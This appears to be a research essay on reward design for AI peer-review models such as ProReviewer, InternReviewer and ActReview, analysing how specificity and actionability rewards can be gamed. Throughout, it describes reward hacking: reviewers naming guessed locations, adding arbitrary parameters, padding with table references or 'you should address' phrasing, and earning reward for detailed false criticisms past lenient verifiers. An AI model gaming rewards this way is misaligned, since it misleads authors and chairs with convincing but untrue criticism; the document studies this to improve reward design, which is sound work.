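The team used its best model to compare 95 human comments with 47 by GPT-4 on the same 20 papers. The model rated the human comments significantly higher on every scale except helpfulness, where the GPT-4 comments scored slightly but not significantly higher. When the first author rated the comments by hand, the human ones scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on all four scales, but these differences could be due to chance. GPT-4 is old enough that the result is weak evidence about current AI reviewers. The papers came from the dataset in *LLMs Assist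 NLP Researchers*, in which experts had already marked deficient sentences, so a researcher could check with fairly little work whether those sentences get lower scores.

### What the training rewards measure

Developers have turned such qualities into rewards for three recent AI reviewers: Fang and colleagues' ProReviewer, Ma and colleagues' ActReview, and InternReviewer, which Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) present in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*.

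| Reviewer | What rewards specificity | What comes closest to testing correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | A judge model's scores for grounding and technical depth | A penalty for citing evidence the model has not recorded |
| InternReviewer | Similarity to human reviews (indirectly) | A check that the model's own searches found the papers it cites |
| ActReview | Criteria that name the missing experiment and where to add it | Criteria that describe the fault and penalise unsupported complaints |

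ProReviewer reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of the paper's claims, open questions and its own notes. Every strength or weakness in the final review has to cite entries in this log. The reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = w_1 r_t^{\text{val}} + w_2 r^{\text{comp}} + w_3\left(\frac{r^{\text{depth}} + r^{\text{grd}}}{2}\right) + w_4 \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{|\hat s-\bar s|}{d}\right)$$

$r_t^{\text{val}}$ is −1 if the step contains an invalid action and 0 otherwise, and $r^{\text{comp}}$ is the share of four required elements, such as a summary, that the review contains. $r^{\text{depth}}$ and $r^{\text{grd}}$ are a judge model's scores for technical depth and grounding. In the last term, $\hat s$ is the model's overall score for the paper, $\bar s$ is the human reviewers' average and $d$ is the range of the scale. The $w$'s are weights.

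No term directly tests whether a criticism is true. The last term compares the model's verdict with the human one, so a review that gives a paper a low score for the wrong reasons still gets the maximum for that term if its score matches the human one.

Ending the review before reading all the main sections counts as an invalid action, which carries a penalty. The penalty makes the model read more, which could reduce any guessing caused by the demand for detail.

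Fang and colleagues also rebuilt ReviewRL, a 2025 reviewer by Zeng and colleagues whose code is not public. They trained it with the same base model, training stages and reward as ProReviewer. ProReviewer averaged 0.57 on their quality measures, and ReviewRL averaged 0.49. This gap probably comes from how ProReviewer collects evidence, since the reward was the same for both. But the measures did not include correctness, and one of the three judges was RevUtil's scorer, which reads only the comments.

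An audit of ProReviewer's log came closer to testing correctness. The cited entries supported 98.3% of the points in the reviews, but 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the paper. A criticism can therefore follow from its evidence even when that evidence misreports the paper. If a criticism rests on three entries, and each independently has an 87.2% chance of being faithful, the chance that all three are faithful is about 66%.

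Su and colleagues argue that judge models' scores change with the model and the prompt, and that training on these scores may favour style over factual accuracy. InternReviewer's reward instead depends on how closely a review matches human reviews in meaning, whether it has the required structure, and whether the papers it cites appear in the record of its searches. The model has to search a local index of 593,092 computer-science papers at least once per review.

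The citation check should stop the model from inventing references, but it doesn't show that a cited paper supports the criticism. The model could still wrongly attribute the authors' idea to a real paper, as one human reviewer did in Deng and colleagues' examples. The index also stores summaries instead of full texts, and these may omit the detail that would refute the model's claim.

Rewarding a model for similarity to human reviews also rewards it for repeating human mistakes. Su and colleagues remove the appendices before the model reads a paper. A model reviewing the reading-app paper would therefore not see the lesson plans and code in the appendix, and might complain that they are missing. If a human reviewer had overlooked the appendix and made the same complaint, the model's false comment would raise its reward.

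### A separate rubric for each weakness

Ma and colleagues argue that a general rubric doesn't distinguish useful requests from empty ones. It may give credit for recommending "additional experiments", but it doesn't specify whether the paper lacks a robustness test, an ablation (removing one component to see what it contributes), a comparison with another method or a controlled test on artificial data. A model can then score well with a request that would suit almost any paper.

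Their solution is to have GPT-5.4 write a rubric for each combination of paper and weakness before this stage of training. It works from a reference comment, a comment of its own and several attempts by the model in training, which show how that model tends to fail. Some criteria are hard constraints, such as not mentioning the authors' later reply. The others have weights $w_j$ that add up to 1 and scores $s_j$ from 1 to 5:

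$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the comment breaks a hard constraint} \\ \sum_j w_j\,\dfrac{s_j-1}{4} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and training favours those that score better than the rest of the group. If all eight name a table, naming a table earns no advantage, so training favours the responses that score better on the other criteria.

One published rubric is for a paper on the geometry of point clouds, which are sets of points that represent a shape. Under a general rubric for this paper, a comment should request more quantitative results or broader validation. The specific rubric includes the detail that the authors judged their test on artificial data only by eye. It rewards a suggestion to vary the curvature or sharp edges of the shapes and measure the effect, and it penalises complaints about missing baselines when nothing in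 the paper warrants them.

Ma and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones. In the first, a judge model scored each response on general qualities without a rubric. In the second, the judge used one fixed rubric for all diagnoses and another for all suggestions. GPT-5.4 then scored the results.

| Training | Technical accuracy of diagnoses | Overall quality of diagnoses | Actionability of suggestions | Overall quality of suggestions |
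|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Plus fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Plus judge without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Plus rubric for each weakness | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

With the fixed rubric, three of the four scores were lower than those of the model trained only to imitate examples. One of them was technical accuracy, although the rubric listed it first and required the judge to penalise invented content. Including accuracy in a rubric is evidently not enough to make a model more accurate. However, accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, just above the two-point threshold below which Ma and colleagues treat differences as trends rather than reliable effects.

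The advantage of the specific rubrics is larger, but GPT-5.4 had also rewritten the training examples, written the rubrics and scored the model's responses during training, so the model may partly have learned GPT-5.4's preferences. This is less worrying because Claude and human judges also preferred the finished ActReview model to three other systems, but they did not repeat the comparison of rewards.

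The specific rubrics also shift the problem of correctness to the writing of the rubric. The judge scores each criterion using the criterion itself and the model's response, so if the rubric describes a fault that the paper doesn't have, the judge will reward the model for alleging it.

### Correctness before and after training

Human ratings of ActReview offer a rare comparison of the same reviewer model before and after rubric training. Independent reviewers identified 175 weaknesses in 50 recent papers without looking at the original reviews. Each model received the paper and the type of weakness, and wrote a diagnosis and a suggested fix. Two annotators then rated the results out of 2 without knowing which model had written each one.

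| Measure | ActReview before rubric training | ActReview after | GPT-5.1 with a structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness is real | 1.67 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| The comment is technically correct | 1.61 | 1.66 | 1.64 |
| The fix would resolve the weakness | 1.51 | 1.70 | 1.23 |
| The comment is useful to authors | 1.61 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| Any technical error | 29.1% | 28.0% | 29.1% |
| Severe technical error | 9.7% | 6.3% | 6.9% |

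With training for actionability, the suggested fixes clearly improved, while the correctness of the comments hardly changed. The reward also penalised unsupported complaints, so correctness might have fallen without that penalty. GPT-5.1's comments were about as correct as ActReview's, although its fixes were much less complete.

In a separate evaluation of 100 cases, annotators counted suggestions that were concrete enough to carry out but scientifically invalid. Rubric training reduced these from 20% to 10% of actionable suggestions. The share was 18% with ordinary prompting of GPT-5.1 and 11% with a structured prompt. With so few cases, the drop after training amounts to ten suggestions at most, but we would have expected a rise if training had taught the model to invent convincing fixes.

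These tests are lenient in one respect, because each paper was already known to have the type of weakness the model was asked about. Ma and colleagues also tried 360 pairs in which the paper did not have the weakness. ActReview correctly made no criticism in 78.3% of them and wrongly alleged a fault in the rest, about 78 pairs. When the weakness was real, it gave an answer 95.4% of the time.

This error rate matters if a developer checks a whole paper by asking the model about each of its 17 types of weakness in turn. Suppose a paper has three of them. The model would produce comments on about 2.9 of the three real ones and about 3.0 of the 14 absent ones (14 × 21.7%). Roughly half of the types it commented on would be ones the paper doesn't have, however specific and actionable the comments were. Even so, ActReview did much better on this test than the strongest competing system, and its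 training had included no examples of papers without the weakness being asked about.

### Specific comments that are not correct

A model can make a comment more specific in several ways without making it more correct. Researchers have seen most of these in AI reviews, but the claim that rewards make them more common is mostly a prediction.

| Way to seem specific | Observed | Predicted effect of a reward |
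|---|---|---|
| Name a location without a good basis | DeepReviewer-14B criticised a figure after seeing only text. 12% of 500 audited ActReview training examples did not name a plausible, concrete place for the revision | The model always names a location, even when it has to guess |
| Ask for what the paper already has | Between 7% and 10% of comments by four systems overlooked something in the paper | The model prefers complaints about missing material, which are easy to turn into requests |
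| Add arbitrary parameters | RbtAct's developers acknowledge precise but infeasible suggestions | The model adds numbers of trials, thresholds or datasets because the judge likes complete plans |
| Present one possible fix as the only one | 17% of ActReview's comments did this, compared with 6% of GPT-5.1's | The model stops mentioning alternatives |

ActReview's tendency to insist on one fix seems to come from imitating examples rather than from the rubric reward, because the rate was 19% before rubric training and 17% after. The rate of overlooking something in the paper also fell slightly, from 9% to 7%. None of these studies measured false comments before and after training on a reward for specificity alone. Mahmoud and colleagues' work on medicine and science, which did not involve reviews, remains the clearest evidence that a rubric score can rise while correctness falls.

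Simple formulas would be the easiest rewards to exploit. Ma and colleagues use one to measure specificity, though not to train the model:

$$\text{specificity} = L + 0.5\,T + 0.3\,Q$$

$L$ is the number of references to places such as a table or section, $T$ the number of different terms in capital letters, and $Q$ the number of numerical expressions. The true comment on standard errors and the false one on starting scores each mention Table 2 once, so both get 1.3 if the "2" counts as a number. The true comment on the reading-app paper's conclusion gets 0. A model trained on this formula could raise its reward by mentioning more tables.

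The formula and rubric scores also moved in opposite directions. After rubric training, the average formula score for ActReview's diagnoses fell from 0.96 to 0.57, while their average rubric score rose from 0.59 to 0.65. The diagnoses contained fewer visible signs of detail but met more of the rubric criteria, as judged by GPT-5.4.

### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is to check every quotation and location automatically. A program can confirm that a quoted sentence is in the paper or that a figure exists, which would catch some invented details. ProReviewer's software already rejects criticisms that cite log entries that don't exist. But these checks would not have caught Claude's false comment on the air-pollution paper, which quoted a real sentence and overlooked the correction described elsewhere in the paper.

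To catch that kind of error, the judge needs the whole paper, including the appendices. Ma and colleagues' reviewer also did better when trained on full papers. On weaknesses that required comparing several sections, it scored 1.49, compared with 1.17 when trained on selected passages.

Training takes more computation if the judge reads full papers. ActReview used about 4,000 examples for rubric training, with eight responses to each, so a judge would have to compare some 32,000 responses with a paper in every pass through the data. It would take less work for a model or an expert to check each rubric against the full paper once, before training starts. This fits ActReview's method well because its rubrics don't change during training.

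A developer could also make correctness a condition for any reward. If $S$ is the specificity score and $C$ is 1 when a verifier judges the criticism to be true and 0 when it doesn't, the reward becomes

$$R = C \times S$$

A specific false comment then receives no reward, provided the verifier recognises that it is false. Suppose detail makes the verifier more likely to accept false comments, so that it passes 30% of vague ones and 60% of detailed ones. With specificity scores of 0.2 and 1, a vague false comment receives an average reward of 0.06 and a detailed one 0.60, so the model would still learn to add detail to false criticisms. This is a realistic concern, because Kim and colleagues found that their AI judge rated technically detailed comments too leniently.

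The reward also needs to favor making no comment when the model is unsure. If the reward is the sum of the comments' scores and false comments score zero, an extra comment can never lower it. The developer could instead add one point for each comment the verifier passes and subtract one for each it rejects. False comments would still raise the reward on average if the verifier passed more than half of them.

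Developers can measure this risk before training. Kim and colleagues' experts rejected many AI comments that came with quotations from the paper, and developers can test a verifier on those comments. If it accepts most of them, it is not ready to set a reward.

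## Correct criticism of a paper's framing that scores low on specificity

A good verifier can stop a reward from favouring false comments, but it doesn't help a true comment that scores low because it is general. Some of the most serious criticisms are general ones about a paper's question, its claim to novelty, or how it gets from its results to its conclusion.

### Low-scoring examples in RevUtil

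Some of the examples Sadallah and colleagues give for the lowest scores on their scales are criticisms that could decide whether a chair accepts a paper. The first example in the table is about positional encodings, which give a neural network the position of each part of a molecule relative to the rest.

| Comment | Score | What it might mean if true |
|---|---|---|
| Using positional encodings for this task "is not new" | Actionability 1 | Other researchers already had the paper's idea |
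| Adding one method on top of others is not a significant contribution | 1 on all four scales | The paper adds too little to publish |
| The transfer tasks are too artificial | Helpfulness 1 | The results may not carry over to real tasks |

Nobody recorded whether these three comments were true, and all are too brief to convince a careful reader. The low scores make sense as feedback to reviewers, because an author who received one of these comments would not know what to do next. The scores make less sense as a training reward, because a model trained on them also learns which faults to mention.

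A model could score higher on the actionability scale with little change to its comments. The scale's example of a 3 is "You should address the lack of technical novelty in this paper." Unlike the comment with a 1, this one doesn't identify the idea that is supposed to be old, but it scores two points more because it tells the authors to do something. A model could gain those points by putting "you should address" in front of its objection, and even more by replacing the objection with a request to define a symbol.

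GPT-4o adds to this problem because it tends to underrate the grounding of comments about the whole paper. Under the scale's definition, a comment that names no section can still be fully grounded if the authors can tell what it refers to. The evidence for this tendency is thin, though, because Sadallah and colleagues looked at only ten large disagreements on this scale, and their examples are comments on writing and formatting, not on a paper's argument.

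Their filters may also have removed the best-argued objections. They kept only comments that began with a bullet point, number or similar mark, and they discarded those longer than about 100 words. A long paragraph explaining why a conclusion doesn't follow would often be missing from the data. The scoring models may therefore have learned what high-level criticism looks like mostly from short dismissals.

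### When the penalty arises

Whether a correct criticism of a paper's framing scores low on specificity depends on the fault, who needs the comment, and what the judge knows.

Some faults can't be traced to a single passage. The main fault of the reading-app trial is that its design doesn't support its conclusion crediting the software, and a reviewer can cite the passages that describe each. But a reviewer who thinks the research question is unimportant has no particular passage to cite, because the objection applies to the whole paper.

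A criticism is less actionable when no revision would fix the fault. Authors can't make an old idea new or rerun a year-long trial before the deadline. A reviewer can still request a change, such as softening a sentence, but it would address only a small part of the criticism.

Other comments score low because they are written for the chair, who needs to know that a paper's main idea is old even if the authors can't change that. Sadallah and colleagues left out reviews' summaries and lists of strengths because these mainly serve chairs, but they kept criticisms of this kind.

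The judge may also lack the paper or knowledge of the field. A scorer that reads only the comment can't check earlier papers to see whether positional encodings were new in this use. RevUtil's annotators had to give such a comment a number anyway. In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) instead let annotators use a separate label for comments that were too unspecific to classify, or that nobody could classify without the paper.

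Four invented criticisms of the reading-app paper show how these conditions combine.

| Criticism | Can the reviewer name a place? | Could a revision repair the fault? | What the judge has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extra reading time could explain the result | Yes, two passages | No, it takes a new trial | The paper |
| Earlier software already adapted texts to each pupil | Yes, the claim to novelty | No | Earlier reading software |
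| Schools choose between the app and books, and the trial compares neither choice | No | No | What schools decide about |
| The title promises results for "children", but every pupil was eight | Yes, the title | Yes, in a minute | The paper |

The criticism about schools would probably score worst, although a head teacher might consider it the most important. The criticism of the title is also about framing, but it would score well because the fault is easy to find and fix. Rewarding specificity is therefore much more likely to discourage some high-level criticisms than others.

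### Averaging over comments

When a scorer judges a whole review at once, small requests can obscure a fundamental objection. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* scores whole conference reviews on RevUtil's scales to compare reviews from different years. It takes six measurements of each review and finds no consistent decline in median quality at the three venues it covers.

| Criterion | Measurement with a language model | Simpler measurement |
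|---|---|---|
| Substantiveness | Number of separate points | Length |
| Actionability | Average RevUtil score of the comments | Number of requests |
| Grounding | Average RevUtil score of the comments | Number of explicit references to places in the paper |

After rescaling each measurement $m_k$ to run from 0 to 1, the researchers take the plain average as the review's quality:

$$Q = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} m_k$$

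Suppose a review of the reading-app paper contains ten comments. Nine are small requests that get a 5 for both actionability and grounding. The tenth is the objection that the conclusion goes further than the design allows, and it gets a 1 for actionability and a 2 for grounding. The review averages 4.6 for actionability and 4.7 for grounding.

If the reviewer deletes the objection, which is the only comment that threatens the paper's conclusion, both averages rise to 5, adding 0.1 and 0.075 on the rescaled measures. The review also becomes slightly shorter and has one fewer point, but reviews contain about eleven points on average, so losing one should subtract less than 0.1. $Q$ therefore rises by between 0.01 and 0.03. This rise is small, but so is the gap at ICLR between the median $Q$ for reviews of accepted papers (0.24) and rejected ones (0.23).

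Giving more weight to significant comments would not solve the problem and could make it worse. If the low-scoring objection counts twice as much as each small request, the average for actionability falls from 4.6 to 4.3, and the reviewer would gain even more by deleting the objection. Adding up scores instead of averaging them would remove the incentive to delete but would reward a reviewer for adding small requests.

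$Q$ is still reasonable for its original purpose, checking whether typical reviews have become less substantive over the years. On a sample of 100 reviews, it correlated at about 0.6 with human ratings of overall quality, and in a second round of ratings the correlations ranged from 0.5 to 0.8. But using $Q$ as a reward would ignore the study's warnings that it can be gamed and is not ready for detecting poor reviews. The study also leaves open how best to combine the measurements.

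### How much weight correctness needs

Suppose a developer instead scores each comment separately and adds a direct check of whether it is true:

$$R = wC + (1-w)S$$

A comment's score is $wC + (1 - w)S$, where $C$ is correctness and $S$ is specificity, both from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the weight on correctness. A true criticism of framing rated 2 on a five-point specificity scale has $C = 1$ and $S = 0.25$, so it scores $0.25 + 0.75w$. A false but detailed request has $C = 0$ and $S = 1$, so it scores $1 - w$. The true criticism scores higher only if $w$ is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43.

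That assumes a perfect judge. If the judge is right 87% of the time about true and false comments alike, the true criticism gets an average $C$ of 0.87 and the false request 0.13. The weight on correctness then has to exceed about 0.50. More generally,

$$w > \frac{d}{d + t - f}$$

where $d$ is the difference in specificity between the two comments, $t$ is the share of true comments that the judge accepts, and $f$ is the share of false ones that it accepts. The table uses $d = 0.75$, as in the example.

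| Judge | True comments accepted | False comments accepted | $w$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.43 |
| Equally good at both | 87% | 13% | 0.50 |
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 0.68 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | No weight is enough |

If about 88% of comments are true, as in Kim and colleagues' study, the lenient judge is as accurate as the one above it. A developer therefore has to choose $w$ by how many false comments the judge accepts, not by its overall accuracy.

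Even with a perfect judge and a high $w$, the true criticism of framing receives a lower reward than trivial comments that are also true. A correct request to define a symbol has $C = 1$ and $S = 1$, so it receives a reward of 1 whatever the weight. The criticism of framing receives 0.85 if $w$ is 0.8. A model that has to choose between the two comments will learn to produce the request about the symbol.

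To reverse this ranking, the reward needs a term for significance. Suppose the criticism of framing scores 1 for significance and the request about the symbol scores 0.5. The criticism then ranks higher if significance has more than 1.5 times the weight of specificity. But this term would be noisy, because even Kim and colleagues' experts often disagreed about significance.

Comparing comments only with others on the same topic, as RbtAct's developers did, would remove the competition between topics but not within them.

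### Why conferences distrust vague dismissals

In the examples so far, the general criticism is true. Often such criticism is false, or the reviewer doesn't know whether it is true. Reviewers who reject a paper as "not novel" without giving a reason are a familiar problem, and rewarding specificity would discourage them.

Purkayastha and colleagues study lazy thinking, the term in natural language processing for reviewers dismissing a paper by a rule of thumb instead of analysing it. The reviewing guidelines they used list 14 kinds. Under these guidelines, reviewers who call results "not novel" must back up such broad claims with references. In a report on the field's 2023 ACL conference, lazy thinking accounted for 24.3% of the problems authors reported with their reviews.

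To build their dataset, Purkayastha and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out suspicious passages from the weaknesses sections of 684 reviews, and two doctoral students labelled 500 of those passages. The most common kind of lazy thinking was demanding extra experiments without proper justification, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors. A demand for another experiment is highly actionable, so this dataset doesn't support rewarding actionability alone.

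Criticism with this label may still be true. The students saw the whole review with the passage highlighted, and they judged how the reviewer argued, not whether the paper's idea was old. They also found the categories hard to apply. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.31 with the original guidelines, and it rose to 0.52 after the team expanded the definitions and added examples. A developer who penalised every comment with this label would penalise some true objections that lacked only a reference.

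Conferences handle this risk by having a person judge disputed criticism. Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review, which runs reviewing for the main conferences in natural language processing, has let authors report problems such as "not novel" criticism without references. The area chair decides whether the complaint has merit and takes it into account in the meta-review. A chair who knows the field can therefore still accept an objection that the reviewer supported badly, but when an automatic reward scores the review, there is usually no person to make that correction.

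The conferences' rule also requires only that reviewers give evidence, not that they suggest something the authors can do. "This idea is not new; two earlier papers describe it" would satisfy the rule if it named the papers, even though it requests no change. For criticisms of framing, rewarding verifiability is therefore fairer than rewarding actionability, provided somebody checks that the evidence is real.

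Specific and high-level criticism can go together. ACL 2021's *Reviewing Advice* asks reviewers to name the papers they think the authors should have cited, because this helps the authors reply and correct the problem. It also tells reviewers to check whether an improvement comes from what the authors credit, which is something the reading-app trial can't show.

### What happens when reviewers rewrite lazy comments

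Purkayastha and colleagues tested whether pointing out lazy thinking improves reviews. Two pairs of doctoral students rewrote the same 50 reviews. One pair had only the existing guidelines, while the other also saw which passages were labelled lazy and why. Two other researchers then compared the versions.

| Quality | Labelled rewrite preferred to the original | Labelled rewrite preferred to the guidelines-only rewrite |
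|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 85% | 70% |
| Justified | 85% | 70% |
| Follows the guidelines | 90% | 75% |

The labels helped the students write reviews that other researchers considered better justified. Truth was not one of the three qualities, so a rewritten false criticism could win as easily as a true one. Some of the difference could also come from one person in each pair being better at rewriting.

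The students without labels often softened a concern by moving it from the weaknesses to the section for comments and typos, rather than rewriting it. That is reasonable when the concern is doubtful. But if the paper's main idea really is old, the chair may read a reason for rejection as a minor suggestion. Pressure to avoid vague criticism can therefore weaken a correct objection even when it stays in the review.

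### Rewriting the objection to the reading-app trial

The general comment on the reading-app paper was "The conclusion goes further than the design allows." A more careful reviewer could write:

> The design can't support the conclusion that the adaptive software improved comprehension, because the app pupils also read for twenty minutes more each day than the others. The extra reading alone could explain the gain, so the paper shows only that the app and the extra time together help. A trial in which the comparison group read printed books for the same twenty minutes would separate the software's effect from that of the extra reading.

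This version names the claim, explains why it doesn't follow, and describes evidence that would answer the objection. The chair can confirm the objection from two passages. If the reviewer has overlooked something, such as a reading period in the other schools, the authors can say so in a sentence. The reviewer may also notice their own mistake while writing, since it is hard to explain why an inference fails without rereading the study design.

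The rewrite also makes the reward easier to design. If the rewrite raises the comment's specificity from 0.25 to 0.75, correctness needs a weight of only 0.20 for the comment to outscore the false detailed request when the judge is perfect, and about 0.25 when the judge is right 87% of the time. Much of the penalty in the earlier calculation was therefore avoidable, and a developer could reasonably train a reviewer to avoid it.

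But no matter how the comment is worded, it remains less actionable than a request to recompute Table 2, because the authors would need another school year to run the trial. If the reward requires something the authors can do now, the model may end with "please soften the conclusion", and the authors may think that is all they have to do. The rewrite also works only if a reader can trace the fault through the paper. A reviewer who thinks schools don't need an answer to the authors' question can give reasons, but can't point to a failed inference.

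The claim that a paper is not new is even harder to support, because the reviewer has to find the earlier work, which can take longer than reading the paper. Some reviewers will remember seeing the idea before but not where. Requiring a reference would exclude a few of them who are right, along with many who are wrong. The guidelines give a good reason to require one anyway, at least for human reviewers: findings often seem obvious in retrospect even though nobody had established them.

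The requirement is easier to meet with AI reviewers, but it is also a weaker safeguard. A model can quickly find related papers and attach several to any complaint, whether or not they contain the idea.

### How far AI reviewers neglect novelty

If rewarding specificity discourages criticism of framing, AI reviewers should criticise framing less often than humans do. Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, an early version of *Mind the Blind Spots*, compared the topics that AI and human reviewers raise. They had eight language models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, review nearly 700 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024. Another model then labelled each strength or weakness by what it was about, such as the method, and by the quality it addressed, such as novelty or validity. For comparison,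 they used the strengths and weaknesses from the area chairs' meta-reviews.

All eight models concentrated on technical validity. They often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticised it, whereas the human experts did both. The table shows F1 scores for how well three of the models agreed with the experts about which parts of a paper had weaknesses. F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

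| Part of the paper criticised | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini | Llama-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Method | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Theory | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Problem, including its motivation and definition | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Agreement was lowest on the problem, the category closest to a paper's framing. But these figures exaggerate the contrast. Two reviewers count as agreeing if both criticise the experiments in any way, and since reviewers nearly always find something wrong with experiments, they will often agree by chance. The human reference may also contain unusually many objections to novelty, because chairs were explaining why they had rejected the papers. Individual human reviewers' comments might have been more like the models'.

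Shin and colleagues also did not check whether any criticism was correct. A model may rarely object to novelty because it misses valid objections or because it avoids the vague dismissals that the conferences complain about. The gap is so large that the second explanation is unlikely to account for all of it, but only expert checks could distinguish between the two.

The models in that study are out of date, but two 2026 studies of newer systems suggest the same pattern. The AAAI survey by Biswas and colleagues recorded complaints about novelty, and Nguyen and colleagues found that most comments about a paper as a whole came from humans. An AI reviewer can still find significant technical faults, as Kim and colleagues' experts confirmed, while saying little about whether the idea is new.

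### Whether specificity rewards cause the neglect

None of these three comparisons shows that rewarding specificity causes the neglect. Shin and colleagues used general-purpose models with no specific training in reviewing papers, so the pattern appeared without a reward for specific review comments. The models' general training may have favoured detailed answers, but Shin and colleagues did not test this.

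The models praised novelty, which suggests a different reason for their lack of criticism of it. If they avoided the subject because it is hard to be specific about, they should have avoided praising it too. A model that works from the paper alone can repeat the authors' claim that their idea is new, but it has to know the earlier work to dispute that claim. A general tendency to be agreeable could also produce praise without criticism. Both explanations would hold even if no developer had ever rewarded specificity.

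Studies that assign topics to trained reviewer models can't show whether a reward for specificity steers a model away from commenting on novelty. RbtAct gave its model the topic of each comment, and ActReview gave its model the type of weakness, so neither model could avoid novelty by writing about something else. In ordinary use, a model chooses what to comment on, and the reward could change that choice.

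Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same model to write whole reviews, rewarding only one of them for specificity. They could then use Shin and colleagues' labels to count how often each copy criticises a paper's novelty or the problem it addresses, and ask experts how many of those criticisms are correct. If the copy rewarded for specificity makes fewer correct criticisms, the reward has caused some of the neglect. If it makes fewer criticisms overall but just as many correct ones, the reward has only removed incorrect ones.

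Before any training, developers could run a simpler check using the comments that Kim and colleagues' experts have already marked as correct and significant. They could sort these comments into criticisms of framing and criticisms of particular passages, then score both groups with the planned reward. The difference in scores would show how strongly the reward favours criticisms of particular passages, even when experts consider both kinds correct and significant.
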